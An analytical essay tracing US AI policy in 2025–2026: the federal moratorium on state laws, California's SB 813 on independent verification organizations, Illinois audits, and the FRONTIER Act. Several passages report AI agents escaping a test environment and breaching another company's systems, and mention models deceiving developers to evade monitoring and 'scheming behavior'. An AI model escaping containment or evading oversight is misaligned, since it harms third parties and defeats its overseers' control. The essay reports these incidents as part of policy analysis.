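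This history is consistent with the defeat but doesn't prove its cause. Fu and Phillips-Robins mainly studied cases in which Congress did preempt state law, and failed attempts might have had many of the same features. The Internet Tax Freedom Act is also an exception, since Congress passed it without a replacement tax. However, that act covered a narrow class of taxes, while the AI clause covered a whole field of law, and this breadth may have contributed as much to the defeat as the lack of a federal rule. A moratorium limited to frontier models would have spared the laws that Republican governors most wanted to keep.

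The Carnegie article also has an example that should concern R Street's opponents, because it shows that Congress can replace a state law with a much weaker federal one. In 2016 Congress did this to Vermont's labelling rule for genetically modified food, less than a month after the rule took effect.

### The White House tries another route

After the defeat, the R Street Institute continued to support preemption and suggested that Congress could pair it with federal measures on model safety, transparency and chatbots used by children. In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered adding a new preemption provision to the annual defence bill. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025), opponents urged congressional leaders to reject both that plan and a proposed executive order. Congress left the provision out of the bill.

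President Trump signed the order on 11 December. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. It also called for a proposal to Congress for a national framework that would override conflicting state laws but not their child safety rules. The president had thus kept the July clause's link to broadband money but conceded child safety, which had helped to defeat the clause. An executive order cannot repeal a state law or stop a state from passing one; only a court or Congress could override the state laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month, and California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. A bipartisan draft bill of June 2026 would preempt state laws on model development for three years, according to *203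 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (Office of Senator Michael Moore, 2026).

### Was it R Street's clause?

The timing supports the idea that R Street influenced the House clause. Thierer's post came out almost a year earlier, and the committee that wrote the clause received his comments about five weeks before the clause appeared. The text is weaker evidence, because although the post and the clause both propose a moratorium, only the clause sets a length, defines its terms and makes exceptions. The clause also leaves federal regulators free to act.

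The R Street Institute's *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* shows that journalists credited him with the idea. It is harder to find lawmakers who credited him, though the committee invited him to testify. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner named Cruz and Representative Jay Obernolte as the people pushing for the pause.

The moratorium was the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, and two of Trump's technology advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). They could have pressed for preemption without R Street. Thierer probably contributed the form of the idea, a temporary pause that Congress could adopt before agreeing on national rules, along with precedents and arguments that its supporters could use.

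## Fathom's workshops and the laws on independent verification

Other people drafted the legislation that brought Adam Thierer's idea to Congress. Fathom, a nonprofit that runs polls and workshops on AI policy, was more directly involved as the official sponsor of SB 813, a California bill that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Under the law, California will approve independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies with the expertise to check AI systems for danger. But before passing the bill, legislators removed most of Fathom's original design, including the legal protection meant to encourage AI companies to take part.

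### Polls, history and 180 guests

Philanthropists fund Fathom, which takes no donations from corporations, including the leading AI developers, according to a notice accompanying its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The notice does not name the philanthropists, so readers cannot tell from it whether any of them has a stake in AI.

*How Fathom's Research Led Us to Propose Multistakeholder Regulatory Organizations*, by Fathom co-founder Andrew Freedman, gives the nonprofit's own account of its plan. Freedman writes that Fathom began by looking at how earlier industries had governed themselves. In 1883, American railroads replaced at least 144 local times with four time zones, which the federal government wrote into law only in 1918. Since 1986, an international community of engineers and researchers has agreed on many of the internet's technical rules.

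Private governance would be harder for AI safety than these examples suggest. A railroad had good reason to follow the common rule, because keeping its own time would have confused its passengers and risked collisions. But a developer that skips an expensive safety test saves money, and other people may suffer the harm.

In polls that Fathom published in 2024, 65% of voters said they would trust a coalition of AI companies, scholars and policy experts to develop rules for AI, compared with 50% for the companies alone and 45% for the federal government. Fathom took this as support for its approach, but the poll described a different arrangement from the one in SB 813. The coalition in the poll included AI companies, whereas the bill at first directed officials to consider how independent a certifier was from the AI industry.

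Fathom also spent several months discussing the idea with hundreds of people. Its 2025 Ashby Workshops brought together more than 180 leaders from business, government, universities and nonprofits.

### Where each part came from

Freedman credits workshop participants with raising the worry that people were designing rules around what current models could do, and that such rules would soon be out of date. Participants also called for patience and a willingness to get things wrong, which Freedman took to require a system that can correct its mistakes. This is the host's summary, so it cannot show how many guests agreed.

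Both points favour flexible rules but do not require any particular institution. For an institution, Fathom turned to regulatory markets, in which the government requires companies to buy oversight from private regulators and supervises those regulators. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, had proposed such markets for AI in 2019. Freedman does not name any scholars, but he writes that the workshops pushed Fathom "in the direction of" regulatory markets, so the guests seem to have helped it choose an idea that others had already developed.

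Fathom's version differed in that companies could choose whether to take part. Several advisers recommended using tort law as the incentive to join. Every state has tort law, and a standard of care that one state defines can influence the others. Tort law already covers physical injury and property damage, which were among Fathom's main near-term concerns.

Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who had become a fellow at Fathom, "helped come up with the idea", according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). It is unclear which parts he contributed. None of the main elements (private regulators, voluntary participation and a benefit in court) clearly began at the workshops.

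### The model in four steps

Fathom describes a system that keeps the company that builds a model, the body that tests it and the government that sets the standard separate. It would work like this:

1. The government decides what an AI system must achieve, for example that it gives no meaningful help with biological weapons.
2. The government licenses private organisations with technical expertise to check for this.
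3. A company that wants approval goes to one of them, which examines the system with its own tools and methods.
4. If the system passes, the company can tell customers so, and it gains some legal protection if somebody later sues.

Independent verification is attractive because tests can be updated quickly. A legislature may need a year to change a statute, while a verifier that finds a test too easy for the newest models can replace it in weeks. The safety standard stays the same, and an elected government remains responsible for it.

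By June 2026, Fathom no longer thought that participation should always be voluntary. It argued that the stakes were too high for a voluntary system when it came to catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. It still preferred a voluntary system for ordinary injuries and property damage. This brought Fathom closer to the original idea of regulatory markets, but California was about to pass a law that made participation voluntary for all companies.

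### From a legal shield to a piece of evidence

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists should keep their records. On 26 March its author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the text with Fathom's plan. The private bodies were then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, Fathom's term. The table shows the main changes, based on the versions and staff analyses in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

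| Version | Overseer | Who sets safety standards for AI systems | What approval is worth in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Each certifier, in a plan the attorney general accepts | A complete defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney general | Each certifier, but its plan must meet minimum requirements | Courts presume the developer took reasonable care unless evidence shows otherwise |
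| January 2026 | A new state commission | Each IVO, in a plan the commission accepts | No special protection |
| July 2026 | A seven-member commission | The commission, in two voluntary tiers | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| Signed law | Government Operations Agency | Nobody; the agency only sets criteria for IVOs | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee explained the problem with the March text by imagining a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars. The company notices serious safety problems but uses the software anyway, and a car kills a pedestrian. The certificate would have stopped the pedestrian's family from recovering damages from either the company or the software's developer.

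McNerney accepted the committee's amendments. In the May version, the company operating the cars had no protection, and the family could overcome the developer's protection with evidence of carelessness. Under the signed law, a court can consider that the software had been audited and decide how much that matters. Consumer Attorneys of California, which opposed the bill in 2025, had argued that courts could already do this, so the law ended up close to its opponents' position on liability.

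The original shield would also have covered misuse. If a terrorist had used a certified model to make a weapon, the victims could not have won damages from a developer that had merely been careless. In return, certifiers would have had to explain how they would deal with specific dangers, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The signed law refers only to "risks" in general.

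The bill stalled in the Senate's fiscal committee in May 2025. That October, Freedman told Axios that a refined version would return in 2026 with a different kind of legal protection. In January 2026, the Senate passed a version without any legal protection by 31 votes to 7.

In August the Assembly's fiscal staff estimated that the commission's ongoing costs would probably reach tens of millions of dollars. By 24 August, legislators had removed the commission and its two tiers of standards. Cost probably contributed, but there were other objections. The state's Department of Technology, for example, had warned that the commission might contradict the department's own recommendations on frontier models under SB 53. The Assembly then passed the bill 67 to 6.

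### What California signed

The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for choosing IVOs and its procedures for removing them. Applicants will propose their own benchmarks and methods. Each IVO must report every year on those methods and on relevant changes to its governance and funding, though it can redact trade secrets and security information. The agency must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies.

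The law explicitly says that no developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to "new audit requirements". State approval of the verifiers is the only one of Fathom's four steps that the law keeps in full. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), Fathom had compared its model in January with the bodies behind American accounting rules and with LEED, a certificate for environmentally friendly buildings. The law is much more like LEED, since participation is voluntary.

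A companion law, AB 1405 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, covers ordinary auditors, who check whether a company has the internal controls it needs to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out the main rules. The agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, after which nobody may sell or conduct such audits without registering. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry or refer the case to the attorney general. Accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the rules because they already have their own regulator.

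Anthropic, which supported SB 813, wrote that auditors examine internal controls, whereas IVOs can assess the models themselves. But SB 813's clause on lawsuits mentions only "an audit". A developer that paid an IVO to test whether its model could help with a cyberattack might have to argue in court that the test counted as an audit.

### How committee staff used their sources

*SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 1 July, shows how a legislature handles expert material. Bauer-Kahan, whose AB 1405 was the other half of the plan, chaired the committee, so its staff were not entirely detached from the plan.

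Staff used research mainly to show that outsiders can find hidden faults in software. They cited a 2014 paper on an American Airlines booking program that put the airline's own flights first. They also cited an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica of racial bias in software that predicts reoffending, and a Twitter engineer's post about an image-cropping tool that favoured white faces. These are good examples of unfair software but offer little evidence on misuse. An auditor can test for bias by comparing how a tool treats two groups of people, but finding out whether a model would help a novice make a weapon requires an uplift study. Researchers running these trials have so far struggled to answer that question.

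Staff made the political case by quoting Anthropic's statements from 2024 and June 2026 to show that the AI company had moved from wanting to try out independent testing to wanting governments to require it. They also pointed out that the latest federal draft used independent verification organizations (IVOs).

The most important citation was a letter opposing AB 1405, in which the California Chamber of Commerce, the trade group TechNet and two other associations wrote that the AI auditing field was "virtually non-existent" and lacked professional standards. Legislators had already dropped audits from several bills, including SB 53. Staff inferred from the letter that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for auditors, which SB 813 would help to provide. This was a clever use of an opponent's argument, but the conclusion is doubtful because companies might also resist audits over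 the cost or the risk to trade secrets. When SB 813 offered a framework, TechNet opposed the bill and the Chamber said it would do the same unless legislators amended it.

None of the analysis's 12 footnotes cites Fathom's polls, the Ashby Workshops or the scholarship on regulatory markets. One supporting letter that staff quoted came from the Little Hoover Commission, an oversight body that had recommended a state AI council. The council would have overseen the state's own use of AI, so the recommendation gave little support to a system for checking private companies.

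Named groups had more effect on the wording than research did. Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety, asked that legislators appoint some of the commissioners, and McNerney gave the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee one appointment each. The Chamber complained that the commission was too small and its procedures unclear. Staff responded with suggestions, such as more employees and specialist working groups, but no amendment. Unnamed "stakeholders" got several more changes, including the clause on how courts should treat audits and a rule to align with existing standards where practicable. Those two changes survived, but Encode's lasted less than two months because legislators then removed the commission.

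### Seven people for every industry

The Chamber's objection to the commission was strong because the same seven people would have had to approve standards for hospitals, banks, power grids and research laboratories. Established standards bodies use thousands of specialists and often take years. Supporters replied that outside experts would do the technical work while the commission provided direction. The final law avoids the worst of the problem because the agency judges verifiers instead of writing standards for AI, but its staff will still need to know whether an applicant's biology tests are good.

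TechNet warned about fragmentation, pointing to an IVO bill in Ohio and a pilot in Connecticut. If each state approved different methods, a developer might have to satisfy several incompatible versions of best practice. Fathom expected the opposite, arguing that states could recognise one another's verifiers, as they do with some professional licences, and so create a national standard without Congress. That could happen, but California's law does not require other states to accept its IVOs.

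A voluntary law should not create conflicting duties, but the Business Software Alliance, the only opponent listed in the Senate's final analysis, argued that the lawsuit clause could make audits "a de facto expectation". Suppose nine of ten hospitals audit their diagnostic software and the tenth does not. If the tenth hospital's software misses a tumour, the patient's lawyer will ask why it skipped the audit. Lawyers could ask the same question under ordinary negligence law, so the clause probably adds only a little pressure to audit. The Alliance also objected, correctly, that the law does not define which standards count.

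### Who pays the checker?

Consumer groups and Senate staff worried that private verifiers would end up serving the companies they checked. The Judiciary Committee's staff wrote in 2025 that certifiers competing for business would have a reason to lower their standards. Fathom had no corporate donors, but it still had a conflict of interest because it could have earned fees under a law it had sponsored. It had told the staff that it was one of only a handful of organisations likely to qualify as certifiers.

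The final law forbids an IVO to accept payment that depends on its findings. Suppose an IVO has five clients that each pay it $3 million a year. If it finds one client's model dangerous, it still gets that year's fee. But the client can hire a more lenient IVO the next year, and the first would lose a fifth of its income.

Legislators weakened the bill's independence requirement at the last moment. On 24 August the text still said that an IVO could have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on a company it assessed. Two days later, legislators had removed "financial" and added a sentence allowing IVOs to charge those companies market rates. In the Assembly's summary of the new version, however, IVOs still had to be "financially independent". AB 1405 also became milder. An early version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit,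 but the official digest of the signed law mentions only a ban during the audit.

Defenders of the model point out that the state can remove an IVO over a conflict of interest. Fathom also predicts a "race to the top", in which companies want approval from the most respected verifier. For that to work, customers must be able to tell a strict verifier from a lenient one, which will be hard if the published methods are vague or redacted. In a framework published in June 2026, Anthropic proposed a better remedy, government or pooled funding, so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer. Government inspectors have problems too. The EU's AI Office, for example, has far fewer safety staff than the experts who drafted its code wanted.

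Evaluators can also depend on developers for computing power. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated a security incident involving OpenAI's models in 2026. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. Few nonprofits could afford such an investigation without the developer's help, though that does not mean METR's findings were biased.

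### A pilot in Connecticut, a duty in Illinois

In May 2026 Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot that is closer to Fathom's original model than California's law is, because it keeps the public standard that California dropped. Fathom reports that the state will set the safety outcomes, independent experts will check whether products achieve them, and participating companies will earn a trusted mark. Virginia had ordered a formal study of IVOs in April.

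An Illinois law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July requires developers of large models to hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which described the bill before Pritzker signed it, auditors can see all the material they reasonably need. They must report whether the developer substantially complied with the law, explain any important deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. State officials can read the full reports, and developers must publish summaries. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

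An Illinois audit mainly checks whether a company has kept its promises, and those promises may be weak. For example, a developer's safety framework might say it will test whether its model helps with biological weapons by asking it 50 written questions. An auditor could confirm that the developer asked all 50 and followed its other procedures. The kind of verifier Fathom wants would test the model directly, and might discover that it helps users when they rephrase the questions. Illinois also tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", although the trade associations had complained that hardly any existed for AI. Illinois requires companies to hire auditors for this narrower job, but California will not require them to hire its approved experts.

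### How much of the law is Fathom's?

Fathom's influence on the bill of March 2025 is unusually clear. It had been promoting private governance for months and had published highlights from the Ashby Workshops in February. McNerney's text used Fathom's unusual name for the certifiers and offered companies the same bargain over liability that Fathom had proposed, and Fathom was the bill's official sponsor. But most of this evidence concerns Fathom's staff and advisers rather than the workshops. The workshops also preceded the bill, but Freedman clearly credits only one idea to their participants, that rules should adapt as models improve, and that idea is too common to trace from the workshops to the bill.

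The signed law is harder to attribute. In January 2026 the Senate's analysis named Fathom as the bill's source. The Senate's final analysis in August named only the author, though the Assembly's analysis that week still called Fathom the sponsor. When Newsom signed the bill, Sen. Jerry McNerney said in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that it put into law a main recommendation of the governor's expert panel. The panel had published its draft report only eight days before McNerney introduced Fathom's plan, so the report is unlikely to have been the source of his first text. It may well have helped keep outside evaluation in the bill after the legal shield was removed. Crediting the governor's experts was also politically useful to McNerney, who needed the governor's signature.

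Other pressures had grown by then. Anthropic wanted independent testing, Bauer-Kahan had been pursuing a registry of auditors since 2025, and Newsom mentioned recent AI incidents when he signed both bills. Without Fathom, California might still have passed some law on AI auditors, but it probably would not have created a separate category of independent verification organizations (IVOs), a term that has also appeared in Connecticut, Virginia and Ohio. Illinois is weaker evidence of Fathom's influence because its rule uses ordinary compliance auditors, and by June 2025 legislators there had already proposed annual audits.

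## Congress in 2026: cyber incidents and the FRONTIER Act

Independent verification reached Congress in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft law that would require the largest AI developers to hire licensed IVOs. Seven weeks later they introduced the draft's rules for frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The same week, news came out that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into another company's computers.

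### What the incidents showed

In 2026, members of Congress cited evidence of two dangers. One was misuse, and the other was loss of control, in which a model does harm nobody asked for and its developer fails to stop it.

In April, Anthropic had limited access to its Claude Mythos Preview model instead of releasing it publicly, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The main worry was misuse. The decision was good evidence of the model's abilities but not of how much it would add to the tools attackers already had. A restriction by one company also protects the public only until a competitor releases a similar model.

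The July incident was a loss of control. OpenAI's agents got out of their testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, according to *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* (White). *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" and sent Sam Altman 16 questions about it. The break-in is also somewhat relevant to misuse, since an agent that hacks a real company unprompted could presumably do it on request. But it did not test whether the safeguards on a public model would stop a criminal who asked for such an attack.

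Other reports concerned deliberate misuse. The journalist Justin Hendrix read out some of the headlines when he opened a panel on 11 September, published as *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (Hendrix, 2026). One was about Iran using an Anthropic model to target US Navy warships, and another was about the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group, trying to build ballistic missiles with Anthropic's AI. Neither was a cyberattack, and the marginal risk from AI is unclear in both cases because Iran and the Houthis already had missiles.

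Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that month that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed lingering doubts about whether agents could damage the country's computer systems (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The incidents show that agents can break into real systems, but they are much weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, which the FRONTIER Act defines by the same casualty and damage figures as SB 53.

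### The June draft

Obernolte and Trahan published their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. They wanted comments from "stakeholders, experts, and the public" before introducing a bill, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft also covered job losses, education, cybersecurity and research.

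The federal proposal's rules for frontier models borrowed heavily from state legislation. *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, compares them with the laws in California and New York and the bill then awaiting signature in Illinois. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have duties only if their revenue exceeded $50 million. Those above that threshold would publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents by the deadlines in California's SB 53. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would also have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

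The draft was stricter than SB 53 in some ways. It did not require catastrophic harm to come from a single incident, so the total damage from a series of smaller attacks could count. An incident could also be reportable even if nobody was hurt. But the draft left out a type of incident that the state laws include, in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring. The omission was odd because lawmakers were worried that year about losing control of AI agents.

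The largest developers would have to hire a licensed IVO within a year of enactment and again every six months. The IVO would check whether the company was following its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Auditors in Illinois mainly check compliance, and judging the framework itself is closer to what Fathom had wanted. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the IVOs and could order extra audits after an incident. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts more than the usual federal salary.

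Representative Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* also lists legal immunity for IVOs if a model they audited causes losses. California legislators had removed a legal shield for developers from Fathom's bill, and the federal draft gave one to IVOs. Immunity might encourage more organisations to apply for a licence, which would help because there are few qualified auditors. But it would also remove one reason for them to be careful, leaving the threat of losing their licence as the main one.

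Two lesser-known clauses dealt with outside experts. One would have required the Labor Department to hold a yearly workshop for economists, AI specialists, companies and unions to examine the government's assumptions about AI and jobs. The other concerned borrowed staff, the subject of Ted Cruz's 2024 complaint about AI fellows. Before a temporary fellow did AI work for a federal agency, the fellow and the agency head would both have had to certify that the fellow would not perform "inherently governmental functions". The clause would not have covered fellows in congressional offices or required disclosure of who paid fellows.

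The draft's most disputed clause would have overridden, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It was much narrower than the 2025 moratorium, because states could still regulate how people use AI and apply their general laws to it. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois bill were the most likely to be overridden.

Both FPF and *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the centre-right American Action Forum, pointed out that the line between development and use is hard to draw. For example, a state might require chatbots to steer children away from talk of suicide. A company could comply by adding a filter to its app, so this looks like a rule about use. If the state instead required developers to train their models to respond safely, children would get much the same protection, but a court might decide that this was a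 rule about development and that federal law overrode it.

### Seven weeks of comments

The draft drew criticism the day it appeared. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The House Democrats' own commission on AI also found the draft inadequate, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. The table compares the bill with the draft.

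| Subject | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Test for the heavier duties | Revenue | Revenue and spending on AI development |
| Outside checks | An IVO every six months for developers with more than $500 million in revenue | A yearly audit for large developers; ongoing assessment by an IVO for very large ones |
| Power to stop a model | Attorneys general can ask a court for an injunction | The Commerce Secretary can also suspend or restrict a model by emergency order |
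| State laws overridden | Laws on developing AI models | Rules on transparency, audits and reporting for catastrophic risk |
| Length of preemption | Three years | No end date |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation for employees and contractors | No channel for reporting violations |

The emergency order is the biggest change. According to Representative Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026), the process could begin when an IVO decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The IVO must then tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary considers whether to act. The summary by BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, confirms that an order could restrict development as well as release. Biden's executive order gave officials no such power, and neither does SB 53. But Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an imminent catastrophic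 risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which leaves unclear how likely the harm must be. This vagueness could help a Secretary act quickly, but it could also help a company challenge the order in court.

Under the new tiers, fewer companies would need an IVO. Obernolte's Republican co-sponsor Scott Franklin argued that this would spare start-ups. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* lists revenue tiers of $50 million and $5 billion. If the higher figure is the threshold for a very large developer, a company with $2 billion in revenue would have needed an IVO twice a year under the draft but only a yearly compliance audit under the bill. The auditor could report that the company had kept its promises without judging whether they were adequate. If a developer has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test, adding the spending test does not answer the California panel's objection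 to judging risk by company size.

Some of the changes address questions that think tanks had raised. FPF and the American Action Forum had asked where development ends, and the July bill defined preemption by its subject, catastrophic risk. The American Action Forum had also asked whether transparency and accountability were enough to control frontier risks, and the emergency power partly answers that question. Neither organisation proposed wording, and other critics of the draft had similar concerns. The two organisations probably helped identify the draft's weak points, but there is little sign that they supplied the remedies.

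The sponsors acknowledged their critics. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, credited "input from researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" with producing a better bill, in Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, agreed that the sponsors had addressed some of public interest groups' concerns. But in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, its president, Brad Carson, objected that preemption would be permanent and that state laws would lose their force immediately, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. Congress could fix that gap by delaying preemption until the first IVOs have their licences.

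Carson's other main objection was that the developer itself would still weigh the risks and benefits of releasing a dangerous model, despite its strong incentive to release. The emergency power limits this discretion but leaves it to the government to intervene in time. Once a company has published a model's weights, an order to suspend the model would achieve little.

Fathom welcomed the bill, and Andrew Freedman praised its "competitive market of independent verifiers". The bill keeps the public safety standard that California's legislators dropped. As in California, Fathom also had a financial interest in the outcome, because it might earn fees as a verifier.

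### Three September forums

By September the debate had shifted from how to draft legislation to whether Congress should act at all. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned, warning that the race to build self-improving models might lead to human extinction. Other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI voiced similar fears, and Dario Amodei urged companies to slow down.

That week, Hendrix asked his panel at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies what they would tell members of Congress. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, wanted the country to rely on its traditional strengths, such as openness and due process. She argued that Americans should know far more about how companies develop AI and who finances it. She also described a data centre in Memphis that had harmed its neighbours after officials rushed the permits. Rules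 that would have protected people already existed, so her example is a warning that a new law on frontier models would achieve little if officials were again too hasty to apply it.

Politico's summit on 16 September had a more direct link to legislation because one speaker, Brett Guthrie, chairs the House committee handling the FRONTIER Act. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, argued for the strongest rules. He wanted to pause the most dangerous research and create a federal agency for AI safety. He and Senator Bernie Sanders had just announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argued more narrowly for accountability. He warned that if nobody is responsible when an agent attacks a company, everyone's agents will end up attacking everyone else's.

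Guthrie preferred lighter rules and thought it "extremely naive and extremely dangerous" to limit American companies and expect China to follow. This is a serious objection to Casar's pause, because the United States would lose time if China ignored it. It is a much weaker objection to third-party testing, which Guthrie said his committee was examining and which would delay a company far less. He also said that nobody except Obernolte had "put a product on the table". That was unfair to Hawley and Blumenthal, but it shows the advantage of having a finished text when a committee chair starts looking for one.

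David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, doubted the catastrophic claims altogether. He called the idea of imminent human extinction a "hoax," a word President Trump had used two days earlier, and said existing rules already held companies responsible for harmful tools. But a person can reject every prediction of extinction and still support the FRONTIER Act, because its threshold is 50 deaths or serious injuries. Sacks's argument about existing rules bears more directly on the bill, though it addresses catastrophic misuse no better than it did in the moratorium debate.

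That month, Brookings scholars also debated the two questions in the title of *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?* The questions are separate, since someone who thinks the danger is real may doubt that any American law can reduce it, and someone who thinks it is small may still support a low-cost law. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission who is now at Brookings, supported stronger public oversight.

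### The other bills

Hawley and Blumenthal wanted a vote on S. 2938, which they had introduced in autumn 2025, long before the Hugging Face incident. The bill would have the federal government assess and monitor advanced AI systems. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a programme in which the Energy Department would start testing systems, sometimes in secret, within 90 days of enactment. The threshold is again 10^26 operations. Testers would estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", including attacks on critical infrastructure, use of AI as a weapon by foreign adversaries, loss of control and "scheming behavior". Giving the testing to government instead of a private verifier paid by the developer avoids the IVO's conflict of interest, but the department would need enough skilled staff to keep up with the companies.

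A third bill, still under negotiation, might require government approval before companies launched certain models. Cruz, who had led the Senate effort for the 2025 moratorium, was working on it with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader, John Thune. People familiar with the talks told Semafor that Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motive. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was promoting a bill with the Republican Nathaniel Moran to require a human-operated "kill switch", similar to the shutdown requirement in SB 1047.

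Lieu and Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois, proposed creating a select committee on AI, with the power to subpoena witnesses, if Democrats won the House in November. Unlike Schumer's forums, it could force companies to hand over records. Its supporters expected resistance from Democrats on the committees that already oversee AI. The same committee rivalry had made Schumer's co-hosts reluctant to claim credit for their ideas.

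Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess that ran past the election. The last action on H.R. 9925 in LegiScan's September record, *US HB9925* (2026), is its referral to two committees on the day it was introduced. As of early December, neither that bill nor S. 2938 appears to have had a floor vote. Both will die if this Congress does not pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

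### Campaign money and a voluntary accord

AI companies and their investors had meanwhile put money into the elections. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that favours a single national standard, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had co-written New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and that ARI's Carson helped to found. Carson therefore has a tie to a company that the FRONTIER Act would regulate, though his criticism of the bill may be sincere.

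If members never voted on the FRONTIER Act, this money cannot have influenced their votes on it, but it may have influenced which bills they were willing to sponsor. Both sides of the industry wanted some kind of federal law. OpenAI also lobbied openly, emailing congressional offices on 9 September to ask for "foundational AI safety legislation".

The White House preferred voluntary commitments. In August it gave a few companies an outline of its framework for reviewing models but did not publish the details. More than two dozen advocates from left and right asked for the details, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the document. On 29 September, two weeks after calling fears about AI a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments described in the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

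Wheeler objected in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope of their own oversight. The White House has since added deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. The companies can also withdraw from the accord, whereas the FRONTIER Act would legally require outside checks.

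### Ready-made options

The dates mostly support the idea that the policy options Congress considered in 2026 came from expert forums. Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed a federal overseer in 2023, and Fathom was promoting private verifiers by early 2025. It is less clear that cyber incidents created the urgency to legislate. Trahan's summary of the FRONTIER Act, dated 21 July, already includes emergency orders, so the sponsors probably drafted them before the Hugging Face news.

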